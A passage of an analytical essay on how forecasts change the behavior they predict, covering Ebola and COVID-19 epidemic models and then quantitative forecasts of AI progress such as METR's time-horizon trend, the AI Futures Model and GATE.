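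Researchers could learn more about the causes of the decline by comparing districts. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas* reports that transmission fell by 94 percent after community measures began in nine outbreaks in remote parts of Liberia. The study compares each period with an earlier one, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Stronger evidence would come from comparing places where beds or burial teams arrived early with similar places where they arrived late. Some of those places could be in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked two months later than in Liberia. Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone*, report that extra beds opened there in December, as cases fell in many areas. Aid that followed the warning is therefore a more plausible cause of the decline in Sierra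 Leone than in Liberia, although cases nationally peaked in mid-November, before those beds opened.

Researchers cannot tell whether the projection brought the aid by comparing districts, because CDC released it to all of them at once. President Obama had announced the American program a week before the release. CDC had built the model several weeks earlier, so officials may have acted on its results before they were public, but Frieden told reporters that other published models gave similar results. To find out how much CDC's own projection added to the aid, a researcher would need to know what governments had planned to send before they saw it.

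## The COVID-19 projections of 2020

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow it. The projection left out people's reactions to the virus. Like the Ebola projection of 2014, it was conditional, and people soon did act to slow the spread. Later that month, a group in Seattle projected about 81,000 American deaths and an almost complete end to the epidemic by early June, which in effect assumed that people would react to the virus and never relax their precautions.

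### Report 9 and its condition

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9, adapted a simulation developed to plan for pandemic influenza. The simulation uses an artificial population whose ages and household sizes match census data. These simulated people live in households, go to school or work and meet others in the community, and any contact between an infectious and a susceptible person may pass on the virus. About a third of simulated infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces and a third elsewhere.

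The total depends heavily on the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infectious person infects when nobody is immune and everyone behaves as usual. Ferguson and colleagues set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. They estimated from Chinese data, adjusted for the age of the British population, that 0.9 percent of infected people would die. In the simulation, 81 percent of the population catches the virus, and daily deaths peak after about three months. Multiplying 81 percent of 65 million people by 0.9 percent gives about 470,000 deaths, close to the 510,000 in the full simulation. The total is 410,000 with an R0 of 2.0 and 550,000 with an R0 of 2.6.

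These figures assume no control measures and no spontaneous change in behavior, a combination that Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely" in the same sentence. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that people would very probably change their behavior even without government orders. Critics who cite the 510,000 as a failed prediction have therefore misread it, as have people who subtract the actual deaths from 510,000 and credit lockdowns with the difference, because the figure also assumes no voluntary caution.

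The scenarios with government measures deserve more criticism. Ferguson and colleagues assumed fixed rates of compliance, such as 50 percent of households obeying a quarantine, and assumed that people would otherwise behave as before, even when hospitals overflowed. Under these assumptions, about 250,000 people in Great Britain would still die if the sick were isolated, their households quarantined and people over 70 kept away from others. Demand for intensive care would peak at eight or more times capacity. They concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means pushing the reproduction number below 1. But if full hospitals had frightened people into staying home, the peak under the milder policy would have been lower. The Lucas critique applies to this kind of omission because the report was comparing policies.

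The suppression scenarios were also conditional. With an R0 of 2.4 and all four main measures in use, the simulation projected 8,700 to 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on how early the government acted. The United Kingdom passed 100,000 deaths in January 2021. The government had not followed the simulated rule for imposing and lifting restrictions, and a more contagious variant had spread by then.

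Some critics also attacked the computer code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the report's tables. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent checker reruns published code. This makes a simple calculation error an unlikely explanation for the 510,000 figure, though it doesn't show that the assumptions were right.

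### A curve that fell too quickly

The Seattle group was the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its paper *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days* (2020) fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths in each American state instead of simulating infections. It used places where deaths had already peaked, mainly Wuhan, to estimate when each state would peak, and it assumed that social distancing would stay in place. It projected 81,114 deaths over four months, with a range of about 38,000 to 162,000, and fewer than 10 deaths a day by early June.

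By late July the United States had recorded about 150,000 deaths, nearly twice the central estimate but still inside the wide range. The forecast for early June was much less accurate, since several hundred Americans were still dying every day. A bell curve is symmetrical, so if deaths take three weeks to rise from 200 a day to the peak, they take three weeks to fall back to 200. In many states, however, deaths rose quickly and fell slowly.

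Fitting a curve before the peak is also unreliable because many different bell curves match the rising side about equally well. Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020), in *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, showed a similar problem using daily case counts from two Brazilian states. Their predicted peak date and final number of cases depended heavily on how many days of data they used.

IHME's curve already included a behavioral response, because it drew on deaths in Wuhan, which had fallen after an extremely strict lockdown. Applying that curve to Florida or Texas meant assuming that Americans would keep their distance just as strictly until the virus had almost disappeared. But when deaths fell, many Americans went out again and state governments lifted their restrictions.

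### The SIR model, with and without a reaction

A simpler model than the one in Report 9 shows why both assumptions fail. The SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick introduced in 1927, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered or died:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day. Dividing β by γ gives R0.

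Suppose a country has 10 million people, an infectious person stays infectious for ten days on average and R0 is 2.5. Then γ is 0.1 and β is 0.25. If 1,000 people are infectious today, they infect about 250 others by tomorrow, and 100 of them stop being infectious, which leaves 1,150. The number of infectious people grows by about 15 percent a day until susceptible people become scarcer. When only 40 percent of the population is still susceptible, each infectious person infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other on average, and the number of infectious people stops growing.

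This peak comes after a little over two months, with 2.3 million people infectious at once. If 1 percent of infected people die, deaths reach about 2,300 a day. The epidemic continues past the peak because so many people are still infectious. It ends after 89 percent of the population has caught the virus and about 89,000 people have died.

β depends on how many people an infectious person meets, so it need not stay constant. The physicist Alessandro Vespignani, who models epidemics, compares this with the weather in an article by Northeastern University (2025). If everyone opens an umbrella, it rains anyway, but if everyone takes precautions in an epidemic, the epidemic changes. Let D be the number of deaths a day, and suppose that people reduce their contacts as it rises:

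β = β₀·exp(−kD)

β₀ is the rate before anyone reacts, and k measures how strongly people respond to deaths. While few people are immune, each infectious person infects R0·exp(−kD) others. Growth stops when this equals 1, so that

kD = ln R0

With R0 at 2.5, kD must reach ln 2.5, or about 0.92, for the epidemic to level off. If 100 deaths a day are enough to make people halve their transmission, k is 0.0069 and the plateau is about 132 deaths a day. When deaths rise above that level, people become more careful and infections fall, until deaths drop below it and people relax, which makes infections rise again. Doubling R0 to 5 would raise the plateau only to 232, because people would respond to the extra deaths.

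At 132 deaths a day, 13,200 people catch the virus daily, a pace that would infect 30 percent of the population in about seven and a half months. It takes longer than that because the plateau slowly declines as immunity builds up, falling to 32 deaths a day when half the population is immune and to zero when 60 percent are. By then about 60,000 people have died, compared with 89,000 if nobody had reacted. The reaction lowers the peak to about a seventeenth of its size but prevents only a third of the deaths, unless a vaccine arrives during the delay.

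Delays turn the plateau into waves. Most people who die on a given day caught the virus several weeks earlier. When deaths reach 132 a day, infections are already above the plateau level, so deaths keep climbing and people cut their contacts further. Infections then fall, but people stay cautious until deaths have fallen too. Once people relax, the next wave begins. Report 9 includes a scenario in which government restrictions produce a similar cycle. Officials close schools and impose distancing when intensive care cases pass a threshold, then lift the restrictions when cases fall, and cases rise again each time.

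Researchers had described the effect before the pandemic. *Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz, 2019) compared an SIR model with fixed behavior to one in which people reduce contacts as cases grow. The two simulated epidemics began at almost the same speed but ended with very different numbers of cases, so a forecaster could not use the early data to distinguish them. When the simulated people reacted, the fixed-behavior model forecast poorly even after repeated updates with new data.

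In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) modeled COVID-19 epidemics in which people respond to deaths. The model produces plateaus, long shoulders after the peak and waves that arise from delays. Death records from many American states had similar shapes. But people usually began going out more before deaths had peaked, contrary to the simplest version of the model, so Weitz and colleagues added fatigue and lasting changes in behavior. In *Characterizing population-level changes in human behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Urmi, Pant and colleagues (2025) analyzed 431,211 survey responses from Americans between April 2020 and June 2022. They found that people avoided contact most in the early months, which also suggests that caution faded. If people tire and the same number of deaths prompts less caution, the plateau rises.

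The first year of American data allowed a rough test of a standard SIR model. Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, calculated that the model had predicted that 10 to 20 percent of Americans would be sick at once and 30,000 to 60,000 would die each day at the first peak. Probably no more than 2 percent were ever infected at the same time, and deaths stayed below 4,000 a day. He compared the behavioral response to cruise control, which keeps a car near one speed on a hilly road. In his model, this response includes officials, who tighten rules when infections rise and relax them when infections fall.

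Atkeson also found that the standard model's long-run prediction was more accurate than its prediction of the peak. He estimated that without vaccines, about 1.24 million Americans would die if people reacted to the disease and 1.49 million if they did not. People become less cautious as the disease recedes, so the epidemic can return until enough of them are immune. But their caution delays infections, which gives scientists time to develop vaccines, and with vaccines Atkeson expected roughly 600,000 deaths. The United States passed a million recorded deaths in 2022, after the Delta and Omicron variants had spread, so including behavior did not make his long-run forecast accurate.

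### Did people act before governments told them to?

Atkeson's equation combines private caution with government orders, which is enough to describe an epidemic's path. But a government deciding whether to issue an order needs to know how much difference the order would make. It cannot find out by comparing people's movement before and after an order, because people would probably have gone out less anyway as deaths rose.

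Goolsbee and Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), compared similar American businesses on opposite sides of a border between jurisdictions, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Customers on both sides faced much the same local outbreak. Using cellphone records of visits to more than two million businesses, they found that consumer traffic fell by about 60 percent and that legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall. Traffic began to drop before the orders took effect, and it dropped more in counties with more deaths.

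That is good evidence that most of the fall in shopping was voluntary. The comparison could still understate the orders' effect if they changed behavior on both sides of a border, for example if a chain closed all its shops in the area or people took a neighboring county's order as a warning. Shop visits are also only part of what spreads a virus, and a customer who stays away from a quiet store prevents fewer infections than closing a school or a packed nightclub does.

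Studies that measure transmission find a larger role for governments. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) used death counts to estimate the reproduction number in 11 countries. They concluded that government measures, especially lockdowns, had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. However, the reproduction number in their model can change only when a government introduces a measure. If people had started staying home in the week before a lockdown, much of the resulting drop in transmission would be counted as an effect of the lockdown. The 3.1 million figure also relies on a comparison with an epidemic in which nobody reacts, the same assumption behind the 510,000 deaths projected in Report 9.

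In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) used the different dates on which 41 countries introduced their measures to estimate each measure's effect. They found large effects from closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing businesses with face-to-face contact. Adding a stay-at-home order had a comparatively small effect. This partly reconciles the two kinds of study, because a stay-at-home order may change little once people are cautious and the riskiest places have closed. But people often became more cautious in the same days as the closures, so the estimates may still include some of the effect of voluntary caution.

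### Does adding behavior improve forecasts?

Forecasters predicting deaths one week ahead can often leave out behavior. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* notes that holding a model's parameters fixed seems reasonable for forecasts about one week ahead, but not for four or more. For longer forecasts, modelers have to predict how people will respond to deaths that have not happened yet.

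*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examines 490,210 forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths that 61 models produced between April 2020 and March 2021, looking one to 20 weeks ahead. Over long periods, models that represent how infections spread did better than models that only extend past trends, especially if their builders reset the number of infected people to match recent data before each forecast. Some of the better models also adjusted transmission for expected changes in policy or behavior.

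These comparisons could not show which features caused the improvement, so Rahmandad and colleagues built their own model, SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. SEIRb adds a stage to the SIR model for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. In the model, transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death, and they can become cautious faster than they relax. Rahmandad and colleagues made forecasts for 53 states and territories from 46 starting dates, using only the data available by each date.

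The full model beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to do. On forecasts longer than five weeks, it ranked second among the individual models. Without the reaction to deaths, it did worse than the median and most of the individual models. Removing the seasonal effect reduced accuracy less, and resetting the number of infected people stopped helping on forecasts longer than about eight weeks. The experiment is strong evidence for including behavior because the versions otherwise shared the same structure and data. But Rahmandad and colleagues designed SEIRb after the waves had happened, and they acknowledge that hindsight may have helped them. Their data also end before the Delta variant and mass vaccination changed the course of the epidemic.

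Repeating the latest number of deaths gave more accurate forecasts than many of the 61 models. The plateau explains why. If people become careful when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, the reproduction number keeps returning to about 1, and deaths a few weeks from now will often be close to today's. Repeating the latest figure therefore benefits from people's reactions without modeling them.

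IHME's later record supports the same conclusion. Early in the pandemic, it replaced its curve with a model of transmission. In what it called its most likely scenario, governments imposed restrictions when deaths passed 8 per million people a day and lifted them when deaths fell. Rahmandad and colleagues rank the model among the best for forecasts over long periods. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that IHME's projections from July 2020 had a typical error of 23.7 percent after 12 weeks, compared with 98.8 percent for Imperial College's projections from the same month, which were separate from Report 9. IHME had changed much else about its model, so the assumption that governments would react to deaths cannot account for all of its accuracy.

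In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) tested three ways of representing behavior on the first wave in nine places, including Bogotá, Jakarta, London and New York, to see which worked best. One model used Google's data on people's movements. Another moved susceptible people into a cautious group as reported deaths rose and let them return later. The third lowered transmission directly, based on both recent deaths and total deaths so far. Each week, they fitted the models to the data up to that point and forecast the next four weeks. The table compares the forecasts with a baseline that repeats the last observed number of deaths, using a score that penalizes both misses and overly wide ranges.

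| How the model represents behavior | Median error, if the last-value forecast scores 1 | Forecasts that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cautious group | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Data on people's movements | 0.67 | 60% |
| Transmission that falls with deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

All three models include behavior, so the table cannot show how much modeling behavior helps. Gozzi and colleagues also tested two simpler growth curves without behavior, and the behavioral models consistently performed better. But the simpler curves also differ from the behavioral models in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the SEIRb experiment.

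The behavioral models also failed in some places. In Rio de Janeiro, the model that lowers transmission directly did much worse than repeating the last value, and so did the movement-data model in Bogotá. Movement in Bogotá had dropped early in 2020, in response to the global emergency, but cases and deaths kept rising. A forecaster who uses movement data also has to guess how much people will move next month. Gozzi and colleagues assumed that movement would stay at its latest level, so the model included only reactions that had already happened.

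Models that forecast well still gave different estimates of how contagious the virus was. For Santiago de Chile, the movement-data model estimated R0 at 4.2, while the other two estimated it at below 2. A modeler who fits the deaths well may therefore still be wrong about how contagious the virus is or how strongly people react.

Pant, Lalović and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, studied this problem in 30 American locations during the first wave. They compared a model with constant transmission to three behavioral models in which transmission falls as deaths rise, one of which uses the exponential formula above. Each behavioral model fitted the deaths better than the constant model in at least 28 locations. The version of the paper published in September 2026 kept only 20 locations, each with a clear and nearly complete first wave, and including behavior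 improved the fit in at least 18 of them.

In all 20 locations, the constant model gave a lower R0 than the behavioral model that Pant and colleagues used for their main comparison, by a median of 1.26, but more total infections, by a median of about 3 percent of the population. With fixed behavior, a wave can end only when enough people have become immune, so the modeler has to infer more infections to explain why deaths fell. In a behavioral model, caution also slows the wave, so the virus can be more contagious at the start and still infect fewer people. Pant and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data for which they knew the true values.

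Their study measures how well models fit past deaths, not how well they forecast. The behavioral models have an extra adjustable number, which nearly always improves a fit, but they still did better in most places on a statistical test that allows for this. Iowa and New York were the exceptions in the published comparison. New Yorkers changed their behavior in spring 2020, but deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically, without the long decline that these behavioral models produce.

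A model that leaves out behavioral change can fit one wave of an epidemic for the wrong reason, as a study of New York City shows. In *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on the spread of COVID-19*, Oveson, Girvan and Gumel (2025) divided people into a cautious group and a less cautious one whose behavior responds to hospital admissions. Fitted to the first wave, their model predicted admissions in the second almost perfectly. A version without behavioral change also fitted the first wave reasonably well but missed the second. The study covers only one city, and the researchers already knew what the second wave looked like.

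Forecasters now include people's reactions in models that they update regularly. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital admissions to estimate how people weigh the risk of infection against the burden of precautions, then produces new forecasts each month from those estimates.

### Reactions to deaths and reactions to the projections

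In all of these behavioral models, people respond to events such as deaths or hospital admissions, but not to the model's own published forecast. In March 2020, however, people could read a projection of half a million deaths before most of them knew anyone who was ill.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that Report 9 may have changed the epidemic it described by influencing what scientists advised, what the government decided and what individuals did on their own. They argue that this influence can make a model's predictions less accurate, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of an epidemic for the better. As with the Ebola projection, a low death toll alone would not prove that a model had done this.

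The timing of Britain's restrictions is consistent with Report 9 having influenced policy. On the day it came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid non-essential contact and travel, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home. The public release probably mattered less than these dates suggest, because officials had seen the work earlier. On its page for the paper, the British government describes the modeling as having informed policy "in recent weeks", and Ferguson and colleagues wrote the same in the report.

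Their account also attributes much of the decision to events. They had concluded only in the previous few days, after running the model with new information, that milder measures would overwhelm hospitals. Patients in Italy and Britain were needing intensive care about twice as often as planners had assumed, and the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could add. Many other countries had already adopted strict measures, as Ferguson and colleagues noted, so Britain might have followed within days or weeks without Report 9. The projection probably sped up the decision, but nobody can say by how much.

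The effect on individuals is even harder to measure. In the United States, Goolsbee and Syverson found that traffic fell more in counties with more deaths, which suggests that people were responding to events. People in every county could read the same projection of 2.2 million deaths, so the projection alone cannot easily explain why people reacted more in some counties than in others. It may still have made people everywhere more cautious, but a comparison between counties would not show that.

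Adding the forecast to the earlier equation shows why the two reactions are so difficult to separate. Let F be the published forecast of daily deaths, and let m measure how strongly people respond to it:

β = β₀·exp(−kD − mF)

If people ignore forecasts, the country of 10 million settles at about 132 deaths a day. If they instead respond to a forecast death as strongly as to an actual one (m = k), a forecast of 132 would stop the epidemic from growing before deaths got near that level. The fixed-point forecast is 66, because 66 forecast deaths and 66 actual deaths together reduce transmission as much as 132 actual deaths would alone.

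Researchers have difficulty estimating k and m separately because modelers update their forecasts when deaths change. F and D therefore usually rise and fall together, and researchers can mainly estimate the sum of k and m. A forecaster who attributes the whole reaction to deaths can still predict well as long as forecasts follow deaths, but she will go wrong when a forecast departs sharply from the current count, as Report 9's did in March 2020, when Britain had recorded fewer than a hundred deaths.

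## What quantitative models of AI progress assume about human responses

Forecasts of advanced AI are even further removed from current events than Report 9 was, because they describe systems that nobody has built yet. The people who can react to these forecasts include the executives who decide how fast AI laboratories train new systems, the investors who pay for the training, and the governments that can subsidize or restrict it. Together they determine how many researchers work on the next system and how much computing power ("compute") goes into it. A model of AI progress therefore includes an assumption about what these people will do, even if that assumption is unstated.

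### A trend line with no people in it

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, produced the simplest of these models. The group times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. METR fits an exponential curve to these horizons, with release date as the only input, and forecasters then extend the curve.

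From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days for systems released since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the measured horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent. Several groups have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. In May, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A forecaster who extends the curve therefore starts from its least certain point. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, every later milestone would come one doubling time sooner than a forecast starting from 16 hours predicts.

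Human responses enter this model only through the slope. If investors paid for bigger training runs because earlier systems had done well, that made horizons grow faster and the curve steeper. Nobody can tell from the curve how much of the slope is due to these decisions.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In December 2025 the group released a more complex model. The model's main early milestone is the Automated Coder, a system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

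The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the compute used to train a system with software improvements that get more out of the same chips. The modelers supply the future growth of compute and the human workforce as inputs, and the model calculates the pace of software research. As AI systems improve, they do more of the programming and later choose more of the experiments, so research speeds up and better systems arrive sooner. This feedback loop depends on people only to keep using the systems, which the model assumes they do.

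The AI Futures Project's modelers first extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. They were never sure which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, so they added two other methods in August 2026. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, estimates that the uplift is now 2. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

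These inputs are rough. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while an experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR believed its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment that falls between METR's figures and the latest survey figure.

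The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue depends on customers, so this method includes a human response, but the modelers use revenue only to estimate how close the Automated Coder is. Higher revenue does not lead the company in the model to buy more chips, because the modelers fixed the growth of compute in advance.

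The model leaves out investors by treating that series as fixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow. By August, their colleague Brendan Halstead expected more capital spending on AI than he had in December, when the group last updated the series. Both were guesses about how other people would spend their money, and the model offered no way to check either.

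The model's dates moved several times during the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he and his colleagues now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. The August update changed little. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that makes even the best human AI researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

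The main reason was a report that METR published on November 5, after examining Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research.

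Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's serious caveats about these numbers. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that estimate very uncertain. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors.

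Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 percent of their model's simulations had AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027 in half of them. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date is the least reliable because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, in a model whose forecast had just been far off for reasons the modelers had not yet worked out.

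### Models in which investors react

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) presents an older model in which investment responds to events. The model divides research and development into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually. Once AI has proved useful, investors put money into it faster, which pays for more compute and brings further automation forward.

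With Davidson's preferred settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people, in about 2040. Compute and software then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Part of the error may be that the model underestimated how much investors would increase their spending, which makes compute grow faster. Including a reaction in a model does not help much if the modeler misjudges its strength.

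GATE, a model that the research organization Epoch AI released in 2025, assumes that investors decide how much to spend now based on what they expect AI to produce later, so spending can rise long before the returns arrive. It also assumes that investors have rational expectations, which makes its predicted path of AI progress a fixed-point forecast. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

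Investors in GATE already know when AGI will arrive, so they cannot all be wrong together, which was the possibility that interested Soros most. They would also ignore a newspaper article predicting AGI in 2034. GATE includes a response to a forecast, but it cannot represent the effect of publishing one, because that effect depends on some people not already expecting what the forecast predicts.

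The British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 deliberately leave out British policy. This makes it easier for officials to add a policy to each scenario and consider what it would change.

| Model | What can react | What it reacts to |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Nothing, though past reactions affect the slope | |
| AI Futures Model | The pace of AI research | Better AI systems |
| Davidson's model | Investment, and the pace of AI research | Events, once AI proves useful |
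| GATE | Investment | The model's own forecast |
| British scenarios for 2030 | British policy, which officials add themselves | Whatever officials choose |

### RAND's criticism

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organization. They call reflexivity an often-overlooked feature of forecasting and describe AGI forecasts as "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They add that a widely shared forecast can be useful because it lets companies, safety researchers and governments plan for the same dates.

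This criticism of the models in the table is right, but Sarma and colleagues give it only three paragraphs. They do not estimate the size of the effect or propose a way to measure it. They also leave its direction unclear. They say optimistic forecasts may speed up development, in part by creating a sense of regulatory urgency, but urgency could just as well lead regulators to slow it down. They later mention that forecasts may provoke regulation with unintended effects.

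They also do not apply the argument to their own assessment of the evidence. In one table of the review, they rate several signals about AGI for consistency and independence, and give the highest rating to both growing capital investment and forecasts that keep moving earlier. But if optimistic forecasts attract investment, as they say elsewhere, the two signals are not independent. Investors may fund data centers because forecasters expect AGI soon, and forecasters may expect AGI sooner because companies are building data centers, so counting both as evidence partly counts the same belief twice.

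Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The chain from laboratory to forecast can be short. The November forecast, for example, drew on data from Anthropic's employees and benchmarks. METR interpreted the data, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecast within five days of METR's report.

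### The case for a conditional forecast

Many modelers would say that they are not trying to predict what people will do. The AI Futures Project said in August that its dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but the modelers had not thought much about this, and some had assumed no such slowdowns. They chose to condition on the fastest feasible progress because they thought this more informative than guessing how much people will slow AI down.

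This is a strong defense, because a forecast that includes a government's response can mislead the government. Suppose a minister is considering a law that would delay the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2033. Her advisers expect her to pass it, so they give her 2033 as their forecast. She concludes that there is plenty of time and drops the law, and the system arrives in 2028. She needed separate forecasts with and without the law. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for this reason. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether she can change it.

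The record of *AI 2027* also supports leaving responses out, because its professional forecasters predicted some human reactions less accurately than technical progress. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that progress on the measures it could quantify was running at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The scenario's biggest error was predicting a rise in public attention to AI, since the survey the project had chosen to measure it showed no rise. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring compute by mid-2026, and the modelers saw no sign that this had happened. These are only two predictions, and the modelers suspect that they chose a poor survey.

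However, the condition does not cover every response. "As fast as technically feasible" excludes restraint but does not determine how much money investors will provide. A country that treated AI as a wartime project could build data centers faster than one that left the decision to private companies, without either deliberately slowing down. If a forecast attracts more capital, the Automated Coder can arrive earlier than predicted while the condition still holds. The November condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, also leaves the amount of investment open.

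Readers can also miss the condition. The November post gives it in parentheses in the text but leaves it out of the full title, which announces that an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast AI self-improvement, now looks likely in 2027. Newspapers did much the same with the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases.

Lifland and colleagues hope that the condition will fail, and in the same post they call it incredibly urgent to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. In December, Lifland argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the dates will be later if laboratories or governments limit the pace. If they do limit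 it and no such system appears in 2027, critics will call the forecast exaggerated and supporters will say the warning worked, as happened after the Ebola epidemic.

Modelers could prepare for that dispute by recording how much compute companies actually used and how long any pause lasted, putting those figures into the already published version of their model, and comparing the result with what happened. The August version of the AI Futures Model makes this easier because it simulates the training of the leading company's system and can estimate the effect of a policy that cuts available compute.

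The effect of such a policy is harder to estimate in advance, for the reason Lucas gave. The modelers would change the compute and keep the other parameters, which they estimated from years when laboratories could buy more chips every year. Researchers who are short of chips might turn to research that needs fewer of them. The original version of the model did not include this shift, so a modeler using it would overestimate the delay.

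### Past responses in a fitted trend

Someone who extends METR's time-horizon curve can argue that its slope already includes the effects of human reactions. Between 2019 and 2025, investors responded to each success by spending more, laboratories raced to match one another, and governments started to pay attention. Horizons kept doubling throughout. A modeler who added an investment response to the trend would therefore count the effect of that spending twice.

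COVID-19 gives this argument some support, since forecasts that repeated the latest number of deaths were more accurate than those from many elaborate models. An extrapolation can be accurate without a theory of behavior, and it avoids the errors that a bad theory would add.

The AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its own model. It had assumed that the present rate of progress was what human researchers would have achieved without AI, although AI was already speeding them up. For example, if AI's help raises the growth of effective compute from 10 units a year to 12, and time horizons double three times a year, each unit produces 0.25 of a doubling. A modeler who thinks the growth is only 10 units attributes 0.3 of a doubling to each. When she runs her model with AI's help included, she gets 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 doublings a year instead of 3, because she has counted the help twice,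 first in her estimate of doublings per unit and again in the simulation. The project corrected this in August.

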